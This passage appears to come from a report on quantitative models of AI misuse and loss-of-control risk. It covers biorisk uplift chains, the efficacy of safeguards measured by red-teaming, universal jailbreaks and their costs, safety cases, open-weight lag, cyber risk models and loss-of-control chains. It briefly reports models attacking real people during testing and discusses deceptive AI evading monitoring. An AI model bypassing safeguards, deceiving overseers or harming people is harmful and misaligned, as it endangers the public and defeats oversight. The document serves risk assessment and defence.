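With the lognormal, a cap above 100 million barely changes the mean. With the power law, each tenfold increase in the cap roughly triples the mean, though the median stays at 40,000. An estimator who used the power law would in effect choose the expected death toll by choosing the cap.

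The tail of Righetti's distribution of deaths may be too thin, judging by figures in his appendix. As examples of small probabilities for reviewers, the appendix lists a 5% yearly chance of a pandemic with 100,000 deaths and a 1% chance of one with 30 million. If both figures are chances of reaching at least that size, one in five pandemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 30 million. Under his lognormal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred would. But these were rough illustrations for natural pandemics, and an attacker might have to settle for whatever virus is easiest to make. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject-matter experts, also thought human-caused epidemics above 100 million deaths were far less likely than history implies.

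D, the average number of deaths per epidemic, may also depend on who the attacker is. One reviewer expected biology PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates, but the model uses 2.5 million deaths for every group. If epidemics started by people without a doctorate killed 25,000 people on average, AI coaching would raise expected deaths from about 3,000 a year to 6,300. With the same D for everyone, it raises them from about 4,100 to 28,000. The lower D would therefore reduce the harm added by coaching by 87%, although the yearly chance of an epidemic would still be seven times the baseline.

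## Safeguard efficacy

When a developer protects its model, the risk chain gains another factor, the share of the added risk that gets past the protections. That share depends on efficacy, which here means how much of the risk the protections remove among attackers who have to get past them, and on coverage, the share of attackers who have to get past them.

remaining share = 1 − efficacy × coverage

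In Righetti's scenario, AI coaching raises the hand-calculated yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.14%, an increase of 0.98 percentage points. The table shows that increase under different safeguards.

| Efficacy | Coverage | Remaining share | Added yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | | 100% | 0.98% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 0.098% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | 0.010% |
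| 99.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 10.9% | 0.107% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10.1% | 0.099% |

At full coverage, raising a safeguard's efficacy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the remaining risk tenfold. At 90% coverage, the same improvement cuts it by only 7%, because most of the remaining risk comes from people the safeguard doesn't cover. A developer willing to accept an added risk of 0.05% a year could not meet that limit at 90% coverage, even with a perfect safeguard.

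The risk estimate is more sensitive to safeguard efficacy than to any other input in the chain. The inputs for attackers and deaths have an elasticity of at most 1. At full coverage, the elasticity of the remaining risk with respect to efficacy is −efficacy ÷ (1 − efficacy), which is −99 when efficacy is 99%. If efficacy is estimated at 99% but is actually 98%, the remaining risk is twice the estimate.

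Coverage should be measured by share of risk rather than share of people. If a developer lets verified biologists use its model without filters, and every biology PhD in the GovAI model qualifies, coverage by headcount is 99.9%, because the PhDs are only 0.07% of the potential attackers. But they account for 12% of the risk that AI coaching adds, so the formula should use 88%, and about 13% of the added risk remains at 99% efficacy. Anthropic also had a gap in coverage when it left contractor chats unfiltered for eleven months, and no test of the filters' quality could have revealed it.

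### What safeguard tests measure

Developers and outside testers measure safeguards by attacking them, which is called red teaming. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

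Bypassing safeguards now takes more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a working bypass for biological requests on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. AISI calls progress uneven, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories and the same model may be much easier to misuse for something else. It also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards will work as well on a more capable successor, which needs its own tests.

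In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI reports the cost for those models as above $14,200.

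That lower limit is slightly optimistic. If the unsuccessful search cost $14,200, then by the rule used earlier for years without an epidemic, the average cost of a discovery could be as low as a third of that, about $4,700, at 95% confidence. This is still 17 times the figure for Gemini. The tests also used techniques that were already public, so they don't show how much an inventive attacker would need to spend.

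FAR.AI concludes from the gap between the models that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to another. A developer with excellent safeguards may therefore have high coverage of the risk from its own model but low coverage of the risk from AI in general.

### From hours of effort to a share of the risk

Red teams report the hours or dollars needed to bypass safeguards, but a risk chain needs a percentage. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), from AISI and Redwood Research, work through one answer for a hypothetical developer.

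The developer gives the red team a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get each one answered. It tests account bans separately, with another team, and adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban. It then fits a smooth curve to the results, which gives E(r), the total time an attacker spends on evasion to get r requests answered.

The uplift in this model is a difference in expected damage, not the ratio used earlier:

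U = R(AI with safeguards) − R(no AI)

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage per success. The success curve p(t) is the chance that someone who works for a time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. Only p differs between the cases. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time, r requests take r/Q without safeguards, and the safeguards shift the curve:

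p(with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r)) = p(without safeguards, at time r/Q)

Put simply, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, and some people give up first.

A made-up example shows how this converts hours of evasion into safeguard efficacy. Suppose a project takes a novice 60 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with it. Suppose the share of attackers who would keep going for at least t weeks is e^(−t/10), so they last ten weeks on average. Then 0.25% of attempts succeed without AI and 13.5% succeed with an unprotected model. The table adds the time spent on evasion, counting 40 hours as one week.

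| Time spent on evasion | Attempts that succeed | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0% |
| 7 hours, once | 13.3% | 2% |
| 70 hours, once | 11.4% | 16% |
| 7 hours, 50 times | 5.6% | 59% |
| 20 hours, 50 times | 1.1% | 94% |
| 32 hours, 50 times | 0.25% | 100% |

Raising the time needed to find a bypass from ten minutes to seven hours hardly matters to an attacker with a 20-week project who needs only one. It matters much more if the developer closes each bypass quickly and the attacker has to find another. The result also depends on how long attackers persist. If they gave up after five weeks on average, requiring 50 bypasses at seven hours each would remove 83% of the added risk instead of 59%.

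### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by choosing a high number of attempts. For each assumption, the table gives the likely direction of the error if it is false and the developer has not made it conservative.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Estimated risk is then |
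|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | AI shortens the work so much that some people do | Too low |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | AI, or news of a bypass, attracts more people | Too low (too high if bans and police reports deter people) |
| Attempts are independent | One attacker's discovery helps the others | Too low |
| AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI also makes a successful attack more harmful | Too low |
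| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They look elsewhere for the answers that are hardest to get | Too low |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | Extra requests help them | Too low (too high if the fixed number is more than they could use) |

Most of the errors make the risk look too low, so the model's estimate is only as conservative as the developer's inputs. The assumption about attempts may be the most important. In the GovAI model, a developer who kept attempts (*a*) at their pre-AI level would leave out nearly half of the marginal risk.

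If attempts merely tend to succeed or fail together, assuming they are independent doesn't change the expected damage, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated. The assumption makes the estimate wrong only if one attempt changes another's chance of success, as happens when attackers share a bypass.

Clymer and colleagues call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They also warn against too much conservatism, since a developer that keeps "crying wolf" with its estimates takes on burdens for no benefit. They consider the method hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

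### Checking the equations

Equation 2 in the May 2025 version of the safety case is meant to give the risk with no AI, but it uses the success curve for AI without safeguards. The surrounding text defines the correct curve, so this is probably a typing error. Anyone who used the equation as written would subtract the risk of an unprotected model from the risk of a protected one.

In the example where evading the safeguards takes 7 hours on each of 50 occasions, the success rate is 5.6% with safeguards, 13.5% without them and 0.25% with no AI. The uplift should be 5.4 percentage points per attempt, but the printed equation subtracts the rate without safeguards instead of the rate with no AI, which gives −7.9. The result can never be above zero, however weak the safeguards are, so every model would pass.

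A reviewer can catch this error by testing an extreme case. If no time is spent on evasion, the uplift should be the full effect of the unprotected model, 13.3 points in the example, but the printed equation gives zero.

The formula also fails at the opposite extreme, even with Equation 2 corrected. If evasion takes forever, nobody who relies on the model succeeds, so the formula gives an uplift of −0.25 points, as if the safeguards had removed risk that existed before AI. Real attackers would give up on the model and work without it, so the success curve with safeguards should never fall below the curve with no AI.

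The outline code for simulating what happens after a bypass appears also seems to contain an error, which makes the risk look too high. The code takes an attacker's progress before the bypass, finds the equivalent point on the unprotected curve, moves forward from there, and then adds the earlier progress again. An attacker with a 5% chance of success when the bypass appears would immediately jump to 10%. Two of the three problems make a model look safer than it is and one makes it look more dangerous, so a reviewer can't assume that they cancel out.

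### Decay and common causes

A safeguard that works at release can fail later, because far more people attack a released model than could serve on a red team. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer therefore keeps testing and, within a month, fixes any serious weakness or restricts access. When they simulate a universal bypass that suddenly makes the safeguards useless, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

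Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary, and the three months depend on example settings. The simulation also assumes that news of the bypass doesn't lead more people to try. If attackers could use a bypass immediately, one month a year without protection would raise the average remaining share from 1% to about 9%. The argument that a month is short enough works only for projects that take many months, and they leave faster threats as an open question.

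Developers often stack several safeguards. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can be misleading because, like identical valves, they may all fail from the same cause. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attackers. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of the added risk remains. If there is also a 5% chance that one bypass defeats all three, 5.1% remains, about 50 times as much. AISI's results suggest that this is a realistic worry, since its universal jailbreaks recovered nearly the models' full ability despite every layer.

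Theft would also remove every layer, because someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run it without the developer's filters or bans. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on the safeguards staying in place. They support this with the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. At full coverage and 99% efficacy, a 2% chance that attackers have a stolen copy for the whole year would triple the remaining share, from 1% to 3%.

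Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, as the researchers did in the laboratory trial with novices, and harm can start in a test. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Whatever protections were running, a filter that screens requests from the public would not cover a model that acts without being asked. A reviewer should ask for an efficacy figure for each route to the model, including the developer's staff, contractors and testers.

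### The case for a high figure

Developers can reasonably argue that these objections undervalue layered safeguards that they keep updating. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, screens both requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report a bypass and updates its defences every 24 hours. An attacker would have to get past all of this repeatedly, over weeks or months, without attracting attention. In the earlier table, repetition raised the figure for seven hours' effort from 2% to 59%.

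The tests tend to be conservative. The red team in the safety case is more skilled than a typical novice, has at least the same resources, and may attempt the easiest requests first, which a real attacker could not always do. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than the seven hours its expert took. It attributes the improvement in safeguards to additional layers at several companies, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of the weaknesses that testers find. FAR.AI's result for the two models that resisted its search is consistent with this.

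There is a good case for a high efficacy figure against novices with long projects who use one well-defended model. The case is weaker for experts, who need fewer answers, and for categories of misuse that the developer defends less heavily. Even for those novices, a figure as high as 99% takes a lot of evidence. If 99% of attackers fail, a red team of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one person who succeeds. To show at 95% confidence that at least 99% fail, the developer would need about 300 independent attackers who all fail, and for 99.9% it would need about 3,000. Red teamers who share ideas are not independent, so a large team of them counts as fewer attackers than it has members.

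### Open-weight models

A developer with good safeguards still has no control over other companies' open-weight models. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from such a model, and its maker can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. How much of the overall risk from AI the developer's safeguards cover therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model becomes as capable as the developer's own.

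Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag had widened slightly from Epoch's October 2025 estimate of around three months.

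The lag differs between fields. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. AISI found 4 to 7 months for two recent open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The blog Interconnects cautions that Epoch's index relies on simple, standardised set-ups, while people use models with more elaborate tools. None of these figures measures help with laboratory work, so a reviewer of a biological risk estimate should treat four months as a placeholder and try other values.

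Suppose a closed model is the first to match the ability of Righetti's AI coaches, and an equally able open-weight model follows four months later. The closed model's safeguards then cover the risk from AI coaching for only a third of the first year. If they are 99% effective, 67% of that year's added risk remains. With a seven-month lag, 42% remains. Raising efficacy to 99.9% would barely change either figure. Coverage would improve if makers of open-weight models could keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data before training can help, though nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice.

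A temporary safeguard can still be worth having. In the same example, four months of protection at 99% efficacy reduce the chance of an epidemic by about 0.32 percentage points, or 1 in 310. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that averts about 8,000 expected deaths. AISI also argues that the delay can act as an "adaptation buffer", giving governments and others time to strengthen their defences before the ability becomes cheap and widespread. A risk estimate should therefore give efficacy and coverage as functions of time, not as one percentage for the life of the model, and include the date when the developer expects an open-weight model to catch up.

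## Which inputs dominate in published models of AI catastrophe

Uplift, misuse base rates and safeguards seem likely to affect an AI risk estimate the most, and a few published models allow a partial test of this. An input drives the change in the estimate if AI moves it far from its baseline value, and it drives the uncertainty if its range accounts for much of the spread in the result.

In the GovAI model, the inputs that contribute most to the rise in expected deaths differ from those that contribute most to the uncertainty. The table uses Shapley's rule to divide the rise among the inputs, on a logarithmic scale and with the hand-calculated values. The last column repeats each input's share of the uncertainty for biology PhDs in the baseline.

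| Input | Share of the rise, AI coaching | Share of the rise, coaching plus virus discovery | Share of baseline uncertainty, PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, laboratory success | 81% | 42% | 10% |
| R, attempts | 19% | 10% | 38% |
| E, release becomes an epidemic | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 0% | 37% | 38% |
| A and O | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The middle column is Righetti's more severe scenario, with D at 10 million and E raised from 20% to 30%. (His printed yearly chance goes from 1.05% to 1.3%, although the change in E alone implies about 1.6%.)

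Laboratory success accounts for most of the change with AI coaching but little of the baseline uncertainty. D accounts for over a third of that uncertainty but does not change with coaching. The 19% for R also depends on the measure, since the added risk would be 46% lower without Righetti's doubling of attempts.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. The SaferAI team sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, then kept those that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Given the last criterion, it is unsurprising that most of the models show AI raising the risk.

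Each model is a risk chain that multiplies four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) to give an expected loss in dollars a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining initial access.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. The team then compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One matched the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other could solve everything on both.

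Human experts supplied these estimates for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates and ranges, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. A single model required about 50 estimates from each person per round, so for the other eight models the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. One human specialist checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

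### What drives the change in the cyber models

The risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine models with the AI of October 2025. To find out why, the team used Shapley's rule on a logarithmic scale. For a pure product the calculation is short:

share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ ÷ Bᵢ) ÷ sum of |ln(Uⱼ ÷ Bⱼ)| over all factors

Here B is the factor's mean in the baseline and U is its mean with AI. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies attempts by 1.1, success by 1.5 and damage by 1.2. The risk rises about fourfold, and the shares are 50% for attackers, 7% for attempts, 29% for success and 13% for damage.

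No factor led in every model, and the same factor could be crucial in one model and insignificant or negative in another. The number of attempts per actor never had the largest share. The simulated experts explained that attackers who try more often are more likely to be caught, and that attackers lack the infrastructure to make more attempts.

The shares don't measure the size of the change. If AI multiplied one factor by 1.25 and another by 0.8, each would get a 50% share in absolute value, although the risk would not have changed. A reviewer should read the shares alongside the total change in risk.

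Some of the negative shares seem to be artefacts. Espionage and ransomware against large companies came out less risky with AI than without it. The simulated experts did argue that current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers a mean even if the most likely value rises. For quantities, the team used a distribution with a mean of

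(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for damage runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, so its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 for the scenario with AI but gives a range of 5 to 20, the mean falls to 11.5. AI then seems to halve the damage, although the expert meant that it would increase the damage slightly. This error makes the risk look too low, and it can occur in any model that compares a skewed baseline with a scenario that has a narrower range.

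The pattern is no more consistent across models when the chance of success is split into its steps. Initial access is one of the most important steps in many of the models but has a negative share in others.

### What drives the uncertainty in the cyber models

To analyze uncertainty, the team used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far the distribution of the result shifts when one factor becomes known. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, and fixing any one left much of the spread.

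The team's sampling method may have evened out the deltas. Each simulated run takes all its values from the same expert, which is a sensible way to keep one person's pessimistic estimates together. But if an expert gives high values for everything, a high number of attackers also suggests high damage, so each factor's delta partly reflects the effects of the others. Most of the numbers also came from simulated experts, who disagreed with each other less than people did.

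The difference is clearer among the nine human experts, who disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason for the gap is that a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The team did not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, which could rise by at most 18% in relative terms.

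The simulated experts matched the human experts to within 6% on average for probabilities, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 54% lower, the product is about a tenth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. In this model, who supplies the numbers therefore matters at least as much as most of the factors.

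The human answers may still be wrong. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to raise, and another gave the same answer for every task. The team also checked whether experts reported wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

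The SaferAI researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. Using them that way is reasonable for the models in which AI clearly raises the risk, but not for the two in which the risk falls, because even the direction of the change may come from the shape of a simulated expert's range.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

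Some estimates don't break the risk into a chain of steps. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then how that risk would change under various conditions. The table gives the specialists' medians from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

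| Condition | Yearly chance | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 |

In the third row, uplift adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the protections remove 0.85, or 89%. A developer can't use that 89% as the efficacy of its own safeguards, because the specialists assumed that the law kept all frontier models closed, that companies protected them against jailbreaks, and that major economies made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, 0.2 points of AI's added risk would remain instead of 0.1, and the share removed would be 79%.

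The survey's results are close to the GovAI model's, but the two are not independent, because Righetti worked on both and used the survey as one of his sources for the model. The survey also counts accidents and state programmes, which the model leaves out.

The specialists mostly expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. If the specialists' answers are taken at face value, their median forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question, the median was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed, or people may have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. Most of Parry's respondents lowered their forecasts slightly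 after seeing how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory trial.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Models of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it, cannot start from a count of past attempts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known of these models in 2021. It is a chain of six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and covers the period to 2070.

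| Premise | Probability | Result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Building it safely is much harder than building an unsafe version that is still attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
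| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Every premise has an elasticity of 1, but the lower ones have more room to rise because a probability can't exceed 100%. As the last column shows, only two premises could lift the product above 10% on their own: the difficulty of safety and the growth to a loss of power. Either would have to reach 78%.

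A health economist later surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of this chain. Multiplying their answers in the usual way gave a risk between 10% and 50%. He then treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the world and simulated many combinations of them. His best estimate fell to 1.6%, and more than half the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, because a single small factor can make the whole product small.

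The step that best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones was whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had gained substantial resources. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts put the chance of failure at three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' overall risk estimates.

Critics questioned the 1.6% figure because it is a geometric average, which gives low-risk worlds much more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 5.05%, but the geometric average of the odds gives 1.04%. Geometric averaging is a common, though disputed, way to combine several people's forecasts, but it doesn't give the probability of an event when one person is unsure which world they live in. If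 the steps are independent, uncertainty about each one changes the shape of the distribution but not the probability of catastrophe.

It can still be useful to know that most simulated worlds are fairly safe, for example when a funder is choosing between research on how dangerous the world is and protection against the danger. But this does not justify cutting the estimate by a factor of ten.

The estimate also depends on the form of the chain. Critics thought that doubts about the form would raise the total. For example, if there were a 10% chance that the chain missed something, and the risk in that case were 20%, the 1.6% would become 3.4%. In a separate analysis, the economist allowed either catastrophe or a solution to the safety problem to come first, which cut the risk by about a third.

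### A bow-tie model of losing control

A bow-tie diagram puts a feared event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. A preprint from June 2026 built one for loss of control by 2070. Each of six causes has a starting probability and two or three barriers that may fail. For an AI that deceives its developers, the central values are

20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

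where the last three figures are the chances that corrigibility training (teaching the AI to accept correction), monitoring and alignment techniques fail. Adding up all six causes gives about 12.4%, and the simulation gave a median of 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The researchers then moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges, one group at a time. The first four rows below are their results, and the last two are recalculated from the values in their appendix.

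| Group | Chance of losing control, low to high |
|---|---|
| Starting probabilities of all six causes | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| Alignment techniques, in three of the six causes | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| Governance, and shutdown mechanisms (separately) | About 5% to 6% either way, relative to the central value |
| Access controls | About 4% either way, relative to the central value |
| All 17 barriers together | 6.9% to 21.6% |
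| Every input together | 4.3% to 30% |

The researchers concluded that the starting probabilities matter most, but that ranking results from how they grouped the inputs. They varied all six causes together, but split the barriers into several groups and left some out. When all the barriers are varied together, their bar is wider than the bar for the causes.

The published 90% range is also suspiciously narrow. The first bar alone spans 9.7 percentage points, while the range for the whole model spans 3.1. Part of that gap is expected because the bar uses the extreme ends of the inputs, but the main reason is that the simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one cause usually offsets a low value for another. If one fact, such as how hard AI is to align, pushes several inputs the same way, the range is far too narrow. The barrier ranges are also weakly supported. Every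 one runs 10 points either side of its central value, and according to the notes, often no source gives the figure.

The researchers mistakenly describe an average severity of 1.85 out of 10 as conditional on losing control, and draw the reassuring conclusion that the mitigating barriers work. Their formula has already multiplied severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives a conditional severity of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum of 10, probably because the model adds up consequences that can occur together.

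### The models side by side

| Model | Harm | Leads the change | Leads the uncertainty | Measure | Ranges assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Economic loss a year | Varies, never attempts per actor | No clear leader among the four factors | Shapley shares of means; Borgonovo's delta | From nine people in one model, from simulated experts in eight |
| GovAI, AI coaching | Deaths from an epidemic | Laboratory success | Attempts by biology PhDs, and deaths per epidemic | Shapley shares and log-scale variance, by hand | 100-fold for both leaders |
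| Williams and colleagues | Chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | AI capability, with protections removing most of the rise | Not broken down | Median forecasts under stated conditions | None for separate inputs |
| Carlsmith's chain, 42 respondents | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | No baseline without AI | Whether people can stop a misbehaving AI | Comparison of simulated worlds | The spread of the respondents' answers |
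| Bow-tie model | Loss of control by 2070 | No baseline without AI | Starting probabilities, or barriers if grouped | One group at a time | 10 points either side for barriers, a quarter to a half either way for causes |

The claim that uplift dominates the change in risk from AI is nearly true by definition, because anything AI alters in a misuse chain is a form of uplift. It is more useful to ask which form dominates, and in the cyber models this differs for each kind of attack.

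Base rates are a stronger candidate for the main source of uncertainty, but only for harms that have never happened. The base rate, R, is one of the two largest sources of uncertainty in the GovAI model. For cyberattacks, where attackers are numerous enough to leave records, the number of attackers did not stand out from the other factors. The size of the harm is also a major source of uncertainty. It ties with R in the GovAI model, and damage per attack is among the quantities on which SaferAI's human experts disagreed most.

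The influence of safeguards is hard to judge because the two misuse chains leave them out. The SaferAI team assumed that attackers have full access to the AI, reasoning that determined people could still get past the protections of late 2025. This assumption is cautious, but it removes what may be the largest source of uncertainty. If each of the four factors had a tenfold range and the share of attackers who get past the safeguards could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, that share would account for half of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, by the square-root rule. The team expects this factor to become more important as safeguards improve, and the two models that withstood FAR.AI's search in July 2026 suggest that this has started to happen.

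None of the models can show conclusively which inputs dominate, because each model's ranking depends on the input ranges its builders chose. In all of them, though, a reviewer who examines only the capability tests will miss most of the uncertainty.

### Asking for the outcome instead

A sceptic could reply that if experts have to guess every input anyway, it may be better to ask them for the final probability than to build a chain. They can then allow for correlated steps and for pathways that no modeller listed, without anyone having to multiply many guesses together.

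The evidence partly supports this objection. Without using the GovAI chain, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected a fivefold uplift among novices to roughly double the chance of an outbreak. A hand calculation with the chain produces a similar result. If laboratory success rises fivefold for the two less expert groups, while PhDs' success and motivation stay the same, the chance rises from 0.16% to 0.33%.

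SaferAI argues for modelling over purely qualitative assessments because published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree and refine the estimates together. The same argument favours modelling over a single overall forecast. If one specialist answers 0.3% and another 3%, nobody can tell whether they differ about the number of attackers, their skill or the virus. With a chain of separate estimates, the GovAI reviewers could see that they disagreed with Righetti about whether E should vary between groups, and someone could look for evidence on that point.

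Direct forecasts also become outdated without showing why. The 1.5% forecast depended on an assumption about what a virology test would mean for real attacks, which no respondent had to state as a number. A chain of estimates would have included that number as the link between test scores and L, and the laboratory trial's results could then have been used to correct it.

A chain is therefore the better tool for finding optimistic inputs, and a direct forecast is a good check on its total. The forecast is most useful when people make it before they see the model's result, which Righetti's eleven reviewers did not do. A reviewer could ask a second group to forecast only the outcome. If that forecast differs from the chain's total by a factor of ten, the reviewer could look first for a missing pathway or a shared error in the inputs.
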